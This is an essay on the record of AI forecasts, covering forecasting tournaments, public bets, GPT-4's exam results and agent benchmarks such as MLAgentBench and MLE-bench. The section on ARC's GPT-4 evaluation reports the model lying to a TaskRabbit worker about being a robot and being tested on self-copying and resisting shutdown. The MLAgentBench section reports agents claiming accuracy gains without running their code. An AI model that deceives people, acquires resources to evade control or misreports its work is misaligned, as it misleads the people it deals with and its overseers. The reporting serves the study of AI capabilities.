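From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The others were "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests but usually had no special knowledge of these subjects. The Institute hoped to learn whether the two groups could persuade each other.

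Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and submitted new forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's results on pandemics. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, thirty days before the release of ChatGPT.

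The AI questions covered MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. They also covered when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, how much the most expensive training run would cost, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would do so. Domain experts gave 9%, but that figure comes from only five people.

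Minerva's result came out during the first stage, and many superforecasters seem to have missed it. Their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, though the record had already reached 50.3% or was about to. They later raised these forecasts. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

In 2025 the Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved out of 172. Its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

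| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Better language models would raise all the scores together, so these are hardly four separate tests.

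The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI results alone are therefore not a good reason to trust experts over superforecasters on technology in general.

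The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100, so a wrong forecast about MATH is little evidence that someone is wrong about extinction.

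The forecasts of training costs haven't formally resolved, but they may be the tournament's clearest failure. Cotra reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares the growth rates behind such figures with those used by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending to grow 6% to 11% a year and the experts 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI used a range of 34% to 91%. Epoch AI also estimated current spending at $60 million in 2023. Growing at even its slowest rate, that becomes about $465 million by 2030:

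$$60 \times 1.34^{7} \approx 465$$

By early 2026, four years before the forecast was due, Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Their figure may include more than one training run, so it doesn't prove that a single run had passed $180 million, but it makes the forecast look very low. Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025, which the same estimate suggests was too high for that date.

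Discussion seems to have made the cost forecasts worse. According to a reader of Cotra's essay who looked up the tournament's full report, the experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters, then lowered them after the two groups talked. The superforecasters were more wrong but raised their estimates by less. Their good record in other subjects may have persuaded the experts.

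### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country sends six school students to solve six very hard problems, worth seven points each. Answers are proofs, so a model can't succeed just by guessing the right number. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

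Yudkowsky also made a public bet about the Olympiad with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The two had argued in November 2021 about how AI would develop. Christiano generally expected progress to be gradual enough to see coming, and Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict. They looked for events to which they assigned different probabilities and found very few that would resolve soon. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes the one they chose, which was whether an AI would be able to win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

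| Forecaster | Forecast made | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | Under 8% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | By October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | By October 2022 | 2.3% |

No money was involved. They agreed to measure the result in bits, using the ratio between the probabilities they had given to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

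$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit},$$

and if none did, Christiano would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}.$$

The payoffs are unequal because gold would be much more surprising to Christiano than its absence would be to Yudkowsky. One bit means that someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, although Christiano cautioned that neither had thought about it carefully enough for observers to follow this mechanically. Neither man expected gold. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

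Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds. Forecasters rarely commit to such updates beforehand, and doing so makes it harder for the loser to decide afterwards that the question never mattered.

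Others were more optimistic. One reader of the post gave 30%, and another, who had helped select problems for a similar competition, thought Christiano underrated how many Olympiad problems a specialised program could work through. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, the probability had reached 58% before a trader bet it down to 40%, saying this seemed like a bargain.

In July 2024 a system from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that Google's 2024 system needed the problems in a formal language, while the 2025 model worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Google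 and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), says its model worked in two exam sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. OpenAI also claimed that it had used general-purpose methods and not built the model for the Olympiad.

Christiano accepted that he had lost. The original challenge required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, which neither company had done. But Yudkowsky had anticipated this and limited his forecast to technical ability.

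Judging by the difficulty of the problems, the models that won gold in 2025 may not have been able to do anything new. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which go from 5 for an easy problem to 50 for a "brutal" one. The five problems that the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's silver-medal system had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The 2025 models did have to be very reliable, though, to write five complete proofs with only one submission each.

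Christiano had anticipated this possibility in 2022, when he wrote that at least one of the four contests in the period was likely to have an easy set of problems. Most of his probability of gold came from such luck, so he separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually number six, at less than 4%. Neither model solved it in 2025. He had also said that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his views in the same direction as solving that problem would, but less.

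But Epoch AI is comparing July 2025 with the months just before it. Google had already announced in May that a model could solve a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. In 2022, most of the forecasters in the table considered this kind of performance very unlikely by 2025, even with a lucky set of problems.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make it as realistic and detailed as he could. Admirers of his later scenario, *AI 2027*, often cite the earlier story as proof that he can forecast AI progress.

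*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) breaks the forecast's first three years into 35 claims and grades 19 as totally correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous, and seven as totally wrong. The share of totally correct claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect for more distant years. Kokotajlo didn't attach probabilities to the individual claims, so there is no Brier score. How impressive 19 out of 35 is depends on whether the claims were surprising or safe, which the count doesn't measure. Some individual claims are more informative.

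For 2022 he predicted the first software libraries for chaining prompts, which pass the result of one language model call to another. He imagined people using them to build assistants that could, for example, buy a USB stick online when told to. Few people chained prompts in 2021, but LangChain, a popular library for doing so, appeared in October 2022.

Kokotajlo expected the largest models of 2023 to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so Kokotajlo's forecast was close, though perhaps somewhat high. The tournament's participants made their forecasts a year after he did but were much further off, expecting such costs around 2030.

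He forecast that 2024 would be a year of disappointment, in which the excitement of 2022 and 2023 faded and chatbots grew more slowly because most people who wanted one already had one. One reader of the grading considered this completely right. Many people did complain in 2024 that AI had not lived up to its promises. But by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, which does not look like a saturated market. At best the forecast was half right, because the part about growth was wrong.

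Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. On 22 November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI that negotiated in English and ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league. That isn't quite expert level, but Kokotajlo's forecast was probably more than two years too slow, even though he expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

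In the scenario, useful AI assistants arrive in 2026, after developers combine language models with the game-playing methods behind the Diplomacy success. By 2026, many people had actually been using such assistants for years. The assistants also developed differently than the scenario described, as developers trained language models by reward on programming and mathematics far more than on games. The forecast is correct if judged only on whether useful assistants existed in 2026, but mostly wrong if judged on when and how they arrived.

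### Why the forecasts were too low

One common explanation is that forecasters ignored trend lines. This fits the forecasts of training costs very well, since the tournament's participants expected spending to grow far more slowly than it had been growing. They made a similar mistake about algorithmic progress. In Hadshar's comparison, the experts' 90% range was 0.15 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7, and the superforecasters' range was even lower. Astral Codex Ten cites a measured rate of about a factor of three a year.

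But a trend line would not have helped with MATH in 2021. Scores had barely risen as models grew, so extending the line would have given a prediction even lower than the forecasters' 12.7%. Christiano likewise said there was essentially no trend to extrapolate for the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the trend rule's good performance in the tournament partly to questions about rare events and slowly changing quantities, so that result doesn't settle whether trend lines forecast AI progress well.

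New training methods contributed more to the mathematics results than to the MMLU results. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had said that scale alone wouldn't suffice, and Google gave Minerva extra mathematical text and had it write out its steps. By Steinhardt's rough estimate, about eight percentage points of the 2023 gain on MATH came from training a model on its own successful step-by-step solutions, and about eleven came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained in general. GPT-4 set its MMLU record with a standard prompt of five example questions, no step-by-step reasoning and no special training for the test. Hypermind's forecasters missed that result mostly because they underestimated what an ordinary larger model could do.

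The remaining explanation is that developers began to use more computation on each answer. An early example was Minerva, which Google had answer every MATH question many times, taking the most common answer. This voting raised its accuracy from 33.6% to 50.3%. It explains less than half of the gap between forecast and result, and even 33.6% was far above the 20% that forecasters considered extremely unlikely.

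Extra computation probably mattered more at the Olympiad. Google's 2025 model explored several lines of reasoning at once. The testing project MathArena gave the same problems to models that were already public, and had each one write 32 solutions and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. MathArena's testers thought this improved the results significantly, but the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still fell well short of gold. According to Epoch AI, a UCLA professor claims to have got a gold-medal score from Gemini 2.5 Pro by organising its attempts differently, with no further training. Nobody had independently verified this when Epoch AI wrote about it. If he is right, the final step to gold required only more computation and better checking of answers. Forecasters in the tournament had already seen Minerva gain 17 points from repeated attempts.

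## November 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first autonomous agents

Most people had never used a language model when OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free web page in November 2022. A year later, by OpenAI's count, about 100 million people were using it every week. The underlying model was already months old when ChatGPT came out, so the release was not a technical leap. AI researchers changed some of their forecasts a lot over that year, but forecasters on Metaculus had made most of their revision before the release.

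### A known model in a chat window

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. It had released another model from the series two days earlier, as VentureBeat (2022) reported. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added further training on conversations and human ratings:

1. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model to imitate them.
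2. The model produced several replies to the same message, and trainers ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score.
3. OpenAI trained the chat model by reinforcement learning, shifting its weights towards replies that got high scores from the reward model.

The usual way to train a reward model is to treat the gap between two replies' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, as a prediction of which one a person would prefer:

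$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores two points higher than reply B, the predicted chance that a trainer prefers A is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the trainers' rankings. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a reply is true. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. ChatGPT was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer replies.

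The extra training improved some answers. When OpenAI asked InstructGPT, an older model trained by the same method, about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, it replied that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

People who already used GPT-3 learned fairly little from ChatGPT's launch, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* covered as the test phase of a chatbot. Everyone else learned a lot, as one reader argued in a comment on Chris_Leong's LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). Before the public had access, he wrote, AI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and people could tell whether a system worked only by trying it. Outsiders could therefore reasonably revise their expectations in December 2022 because of abilities that insiders had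 known about for months.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It had tested the model on exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. Some questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower result. These are some of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

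| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 | 163 |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high-school course) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hard programming problems from Leetcode | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AMC 10 (high-school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |

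The AMC 10 has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a correct answer, so random guessing scores 30 on average. The contest also gives 1.5 points for each question left blank, so an empty paper scores 37.5, which is more than GPT-4 scored. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad 28 months after GPT-4's release.

OpenAI had made some forecasts of its own. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it predicted the model's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. It fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, the largest of which had used a ten-thousandth of the computation $C$:

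$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, excluding the 15 hardest. Those predictions were mostly good too, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

So OpenAI could forecast some things about its next model much better than the tournament's participants could forecast MATH. But a loss can't be converted into a bar exam score, and the technical report contains no advance forecast of any exam. OpenAI also described a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the trend line would have predicted the wrong direction.

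### The bar exam percentile

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI estimated that the model's bar exam score put it in about the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with the 10th for GPT-3.5. This became probably the most famous number in the report. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed that the 90th-percentile estimate came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so they scored well below the usual candidates.

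GPT-4's ranking drops considerably when it is compared with other groups. The figures below for first-time takers come from The Tech Tribune's *MIT: GPT-4 Did Not Score 90th Percentile on Bar Exam*. Those for July takers and qualified lawyers come from *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Martínez's analysis.

| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Written parts |
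|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July takers | 68th | Below average |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| Qualified lawyers | 45th | 15th |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez considers first-time takers the fairest group to compare with GPT-4, or people who passed if the question is how it compares with a lawyer. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion.

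The percentile matters little as a measure of progress, though. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* found GPT-3.5 about 17% behind human candidates on the multiple-choice questions. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 75% against a human average of 68%, according to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The outside researchers measured GPT-4's total score at 297, which is enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). The percentile matters more for judging whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work, and its low ranking on the written parts is probably the more relevant figure for that.

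### Two sceptics

Bryan Caplan, an economist known for winning public bets, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argued that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. He bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. Barnett would win if an AI he chose by 30 January 2029 got an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, taking each once.

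One reader objected under the post that someone who follows this base rate will be right at least 95% of the time and still miss every technology that matters. GPT-4 took the same midterm three months after ChatGPT and scored 73 out of 100, where an A starts at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B within three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had leaked into the training data, so he tried a newer midterm. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reported another A, with 74 points out of 90.

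Caplan had meanwhile put his chance of still winning at 10% to 15%. If results on the six exams are independent, that is about what one would expect from an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each:

$$0.9^6 + 6 \times 0.9^5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.89$$

The bet is formally open until 2029, but Caplan's timetable was clearly wrong. However, his exams may have been unusually easy for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on an exam made of questions from a second-year course at the University of Rochester, up from ChatGPT's zero.

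Before GPT-4 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting full access, he and a colleague would find many failures in its reasoning about physics, time and causes. He was almost certainly right, since OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. But someone determined to find failures can do so whether a model fails on half of all questions or on one in a hundred, so his prediction was of little use for judging the speed of progress. It was a useful warning to anyone who planned to let GPT-4 work unsupervised.

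### Testing GPT-4 as an agent

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI risks. ARC ran GPT-4 as an agent that could execute code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then studied whether such an agent, running on a rented server with a little money, could, without help, earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

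The tasks included sending a deceptive email to a particular person, hiding traces on a server and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In the best-known test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

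The story spread much more widely than the overall result, which was that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. The model could tell a convincing lie but couldn't carry out the other steps of a long plan. But the test was preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the tasks and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

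### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, anyone with programming experience could try something similar at home. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI. Both were fairly small programs that called an existing language model again and again. Kokotajlo had predicted assistants built this way for 2022. Suppose a user wants a cheap weekend trip for four people:

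1. **Goal.** The user types in the request.
2. **Task list.** The model breaks it into tasks, such as finding cities with cheap flights and comparing hotels.
3. **Action.** The program sends the first task back to the model together with the goal and some earlier results. In AutoGPT, the model can reply with a command, such as a web search, which the program executes.
4. **Result.** The program saves what came back.
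5. **New task.** The model reads the result, adds tasks to the list and puts them in order. The program then returns to step 3.

Few users got a finished trip this way. The agents often repeated searches they had already done, or added tasks faster than they completed them. Neither program had a dependable way to check results, so the model could also misread a price in the first search and then plan the whole weekend around it.

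Even a small error rate ruins a long task if nobody corrects the errors. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

| Success per step | Success on 20 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
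| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The 95% is an example, not a measurement of AutoGPT, and the result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective success rate rises from 95% to 99% per step, and from 36% to 82% for the whole task. If half of all tasks are easy and produce no errors, while the other half have a 90% success rate per step, the average is still 95% per step, but 56% of tasks succeed. But one error can also make the next more likely, as with the misread price.

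The last column is the most important for forecasting. An improvement from 95% to 99% lets the agent complete tasks five times as long, even though it looks small on a benchmark of single questions. Someone in 2023 could therefore think that agents were useless and still expect them to improve quickly.

ARC's testing team published a more systematic study later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team built four agents from language models and tools and gave them twelve tasks. These ranged from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, according to *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team thought that better prompts and surrounding software could help considerably, and that fine-tuning models for unrelated purposes could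 also make agents more capable.

### How opinions and forecasts moved

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many well-known researchers signed, but no leading laboratory paused. In a YouGov poll in early April, 46% of American adults said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI would end the human race.

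Metaculus had two questions about when AGI would arrive. The "weak" version required a single system that could, among other things, solve SAT mathematics problems from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version also required a two-hour conversation with a person trying to expose the system as a machine, and enough robotic skill to assemble a car. The October 2022 figure below comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and the others come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

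| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| About a year before the last row | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | – |
| After GPT-4's release | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The forecast date for weak AGI moved nearly 17 years earlier, and about 14 of those years came before ChatGPT. Readers of Chris_Leong's post noticed a similar pattern in the question about stronger AGI, with a steep drop around the start of 2022. One dated the drop to December 2021, before the strong models of 2022 that could otherwise have explained it. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify the month, and suggested that early work on step-by-step reasoning had contributed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have confirmed what these forecasters already believed, or the date may already have been too close for the new models to change it much.

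Forecasts for the stronger AGI had been falling by 5.5 years per year. One reader fitted a line to them and found that the forecast date would match the current date in October 2025, or on 31 October 2023 using only forecasts since 2022. Such a trend is weak evidence of when the event will happen. If forecasters could see that their date would keep falling, they should have moved it all the way at once. The January 2026 date for weak AGI was too early, since Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026.

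The AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023 had a very different group of respondents, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), that year was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

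The 13-year shift reflects a change in researchers' views, although the question's wording had a larger effect. Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Both surveys combined the two wordings, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Respondents changed their forecasts for HLMI much more than their forecasts for narrow tasks, which is harder to explain. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks from the earlier surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, partly because most of the tasks were already less than ten years away and couldn't have moved thirteen years, as the HLMI forecast did. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027, and in 2016 it had been 2025.

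As in 2016, the researchers expected machines to automate every occupation much later than every task, this time almost 70 years later, in 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. They had also just answered questions about surgeons, truck drivers and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem further off.

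The 2023 survey also asked when AI could do AI research tasks. One task was to download an open-source language model and, given only a one-sentence description, fine-tune it to improve its score on a benchmark chosen beforehand. The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by 2028. They thought it would take 12 years before AI could replicate a good machine-learning paper, and 19 before it could do the research for one and write it.

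## 2024: tests of whether agents can build machine-learning models

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of fine-tuning a model on its own by 2028. Hardly anyone had measured how well agents did that kind of work. Around the time of the survey, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) introduced *MLAgentBench*, which they call the first benchmark for it. They gave a language model a description of a machine-learning task, the data and usually some starter code, and let it edit files and run scripts until it submitted an answer.

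The 13 tasks ranged from classifying small photographs to predicting the course of Parkinson's disease. An attempt counted as a success if the final result was at least 10% better than the starter code's. The best model was Claude 3 Opus, which a later version of the paper added. It succeeded in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4. Opus succeeded every time at predicting house prices, an introductory exercise, but never at BabyLM, which involves training a language model on only 10 million words.

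This standard was low and somewhat noisy. On two tasks, the starter code itself has a listed success rate of about 40%, presumably because its score varied a lot between runs, so some of the agents' successes on those tasks may have been luck.

Many agents failed in ways familiar to users of AutoGPT. Some edited the training script for the photograph task and reported better accuracy without running it. Others chose a bad plan in the first few steps and rarely recovered. Longer runs tended to produce worse results for every model except Opus.

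Running GPT-4-turbo once on all 13 of the benchmark's tasks cost about $60. Huang and colleagues put the cost per completed task at $231, but they seem to have divided the $60 total by the 26% success rate. At that rate, one run completes about 3.4 tasks, so the figure should be about $18.

### Competing for Kaggle medals

By late 2026, developers of new agents were more likely to report results on a harder benchmark, which OpenAI published in October 2024. It uses Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given prediction problem, often for prize money. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned 75 finished competitions into tasks for agents. An agent gets the description and data, one GPU (the kind of chip that trains models) and 24 hours. A grading program then compares its score with those of the original competitors and awards medals by Kaggle's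 rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal. The human competitors often had weeks or months, but some competed in 2013 with the methods of that time, while an agent can start from pretrained models that didn't exist then.

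A language model needs a surrounding program, or scaffold, to work for 24 hours. The most successful one at launch was AIDE, whose developers had designed it for Kaggle competitions. It works like this:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a complete script that trains a model and produces predictions.
2. **Run.** AIDE executes the script and records either an error or a score on data held back from training.
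3. **Debug.** If the script crashed, the model reads the error and rewrites the code.
4. **Improve.** If it worked, AIDE can ask the model for a better version. It keeps the old one, so the scripts form a branching tree, and it concentrates on the most promising branches.

AIDE repeats this until time runs out or it has 500 scripts, then submits the one that seems best. The agent can use a server to check whether its file has the right format, but it never sees its score on the real test data.

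### One competition from data to submission

Later agents use more elaborate versions of this loop. *AIBuildAI* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such agent handled a competition to find contrails, the condensation trails behind aircraft, in satellite images. MLAgentBench had included the same competition, but there an agent only had to improve on the starter code by 10%.

1. The agent received satellite images in several wavelength bands, with the contrail pixels marked in the training images.
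2. A sub-agent called the designer proposed seven models, and a manager agent chose four of them.
3. Another sub-agent wrote the code and fixed its errors. A third trained the models and adjusted their settings.
4. After seeing the first results, the manager had two of the designs revised. One got a different measure of error to train on, and the other a new schedule for how fast its weights should change.
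5. The agent combined the two strongest models. For each pixel it averaged their probabilities, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and marked the pixel as contrail if the result was above 0.8.
6. It applied this to the test images and submitted the predictions.

The grading program compares the set of pixels the agent marked, $A$, with the true contrail pixels, $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

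If an agent marks 100 pixels, the real contrail has 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 120/180, or about 0.67. The agent scored 0.660 by choosing, tuning and combining known network designs, which is also how many people compete on Kaggle.

### Results at launch

With AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and GPT-4o in 8.7%. With two general-purpose scaffolds, GPT-4o won medals in only 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. *AIDE* (2025) attributes the difference to the other scaffolds stopping early or failing to improve their solutions step by step. Some runs ended within minutes, although the agents were instructed to use the full day. AIDE's developers had reported that it beat more than half of human competitors on a different set of Kaggle competitions, but on MLE-bench, the models available at the time of that report beat the median competitor only about 10% of the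 time.

The agents also managed their resources badly. They started programs that overloaded the machine's memory, which ended the run, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. GPT-4o did about equally well with no GPU, one GPU or two. Chan and colleagues read some of the logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second. About 17% of o1-preview's attempts produced no valid submission.

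More attempts helped considerably. The chance of at least one medal in eight attempts was 34.1% for o1-preview, twice its rate for a single attempt. If an agent made $n$ attempts at a competition and $c$ of them won medals, one can estimate its chance of a medal within $k$ attempts as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over all competitions. For example, if one attempt in 16 won a medal, a random selection of eight includes it half the time.

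If every attempt at every competition had the same 16.9% chance of a medal, eight attempts would yield at least one medal about 77% of the time, since $1 - 0.831^8 \approx 0.77$, rather than 34.1%. So o1-preview must have kept winning medals in the same competitions while having almost no chance in most of the others. Achieving 34.1% in practice would also require picking the winning attempt out of the eight, and the agent would sometimes pick the wrong one because it can't see its test scores.

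### From 17% to over 70%

The table below shows some later results. The first five come from the leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page, which gives a slightly higher figure for AIDE than the original paper does. The last comes from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Agent | Language model | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
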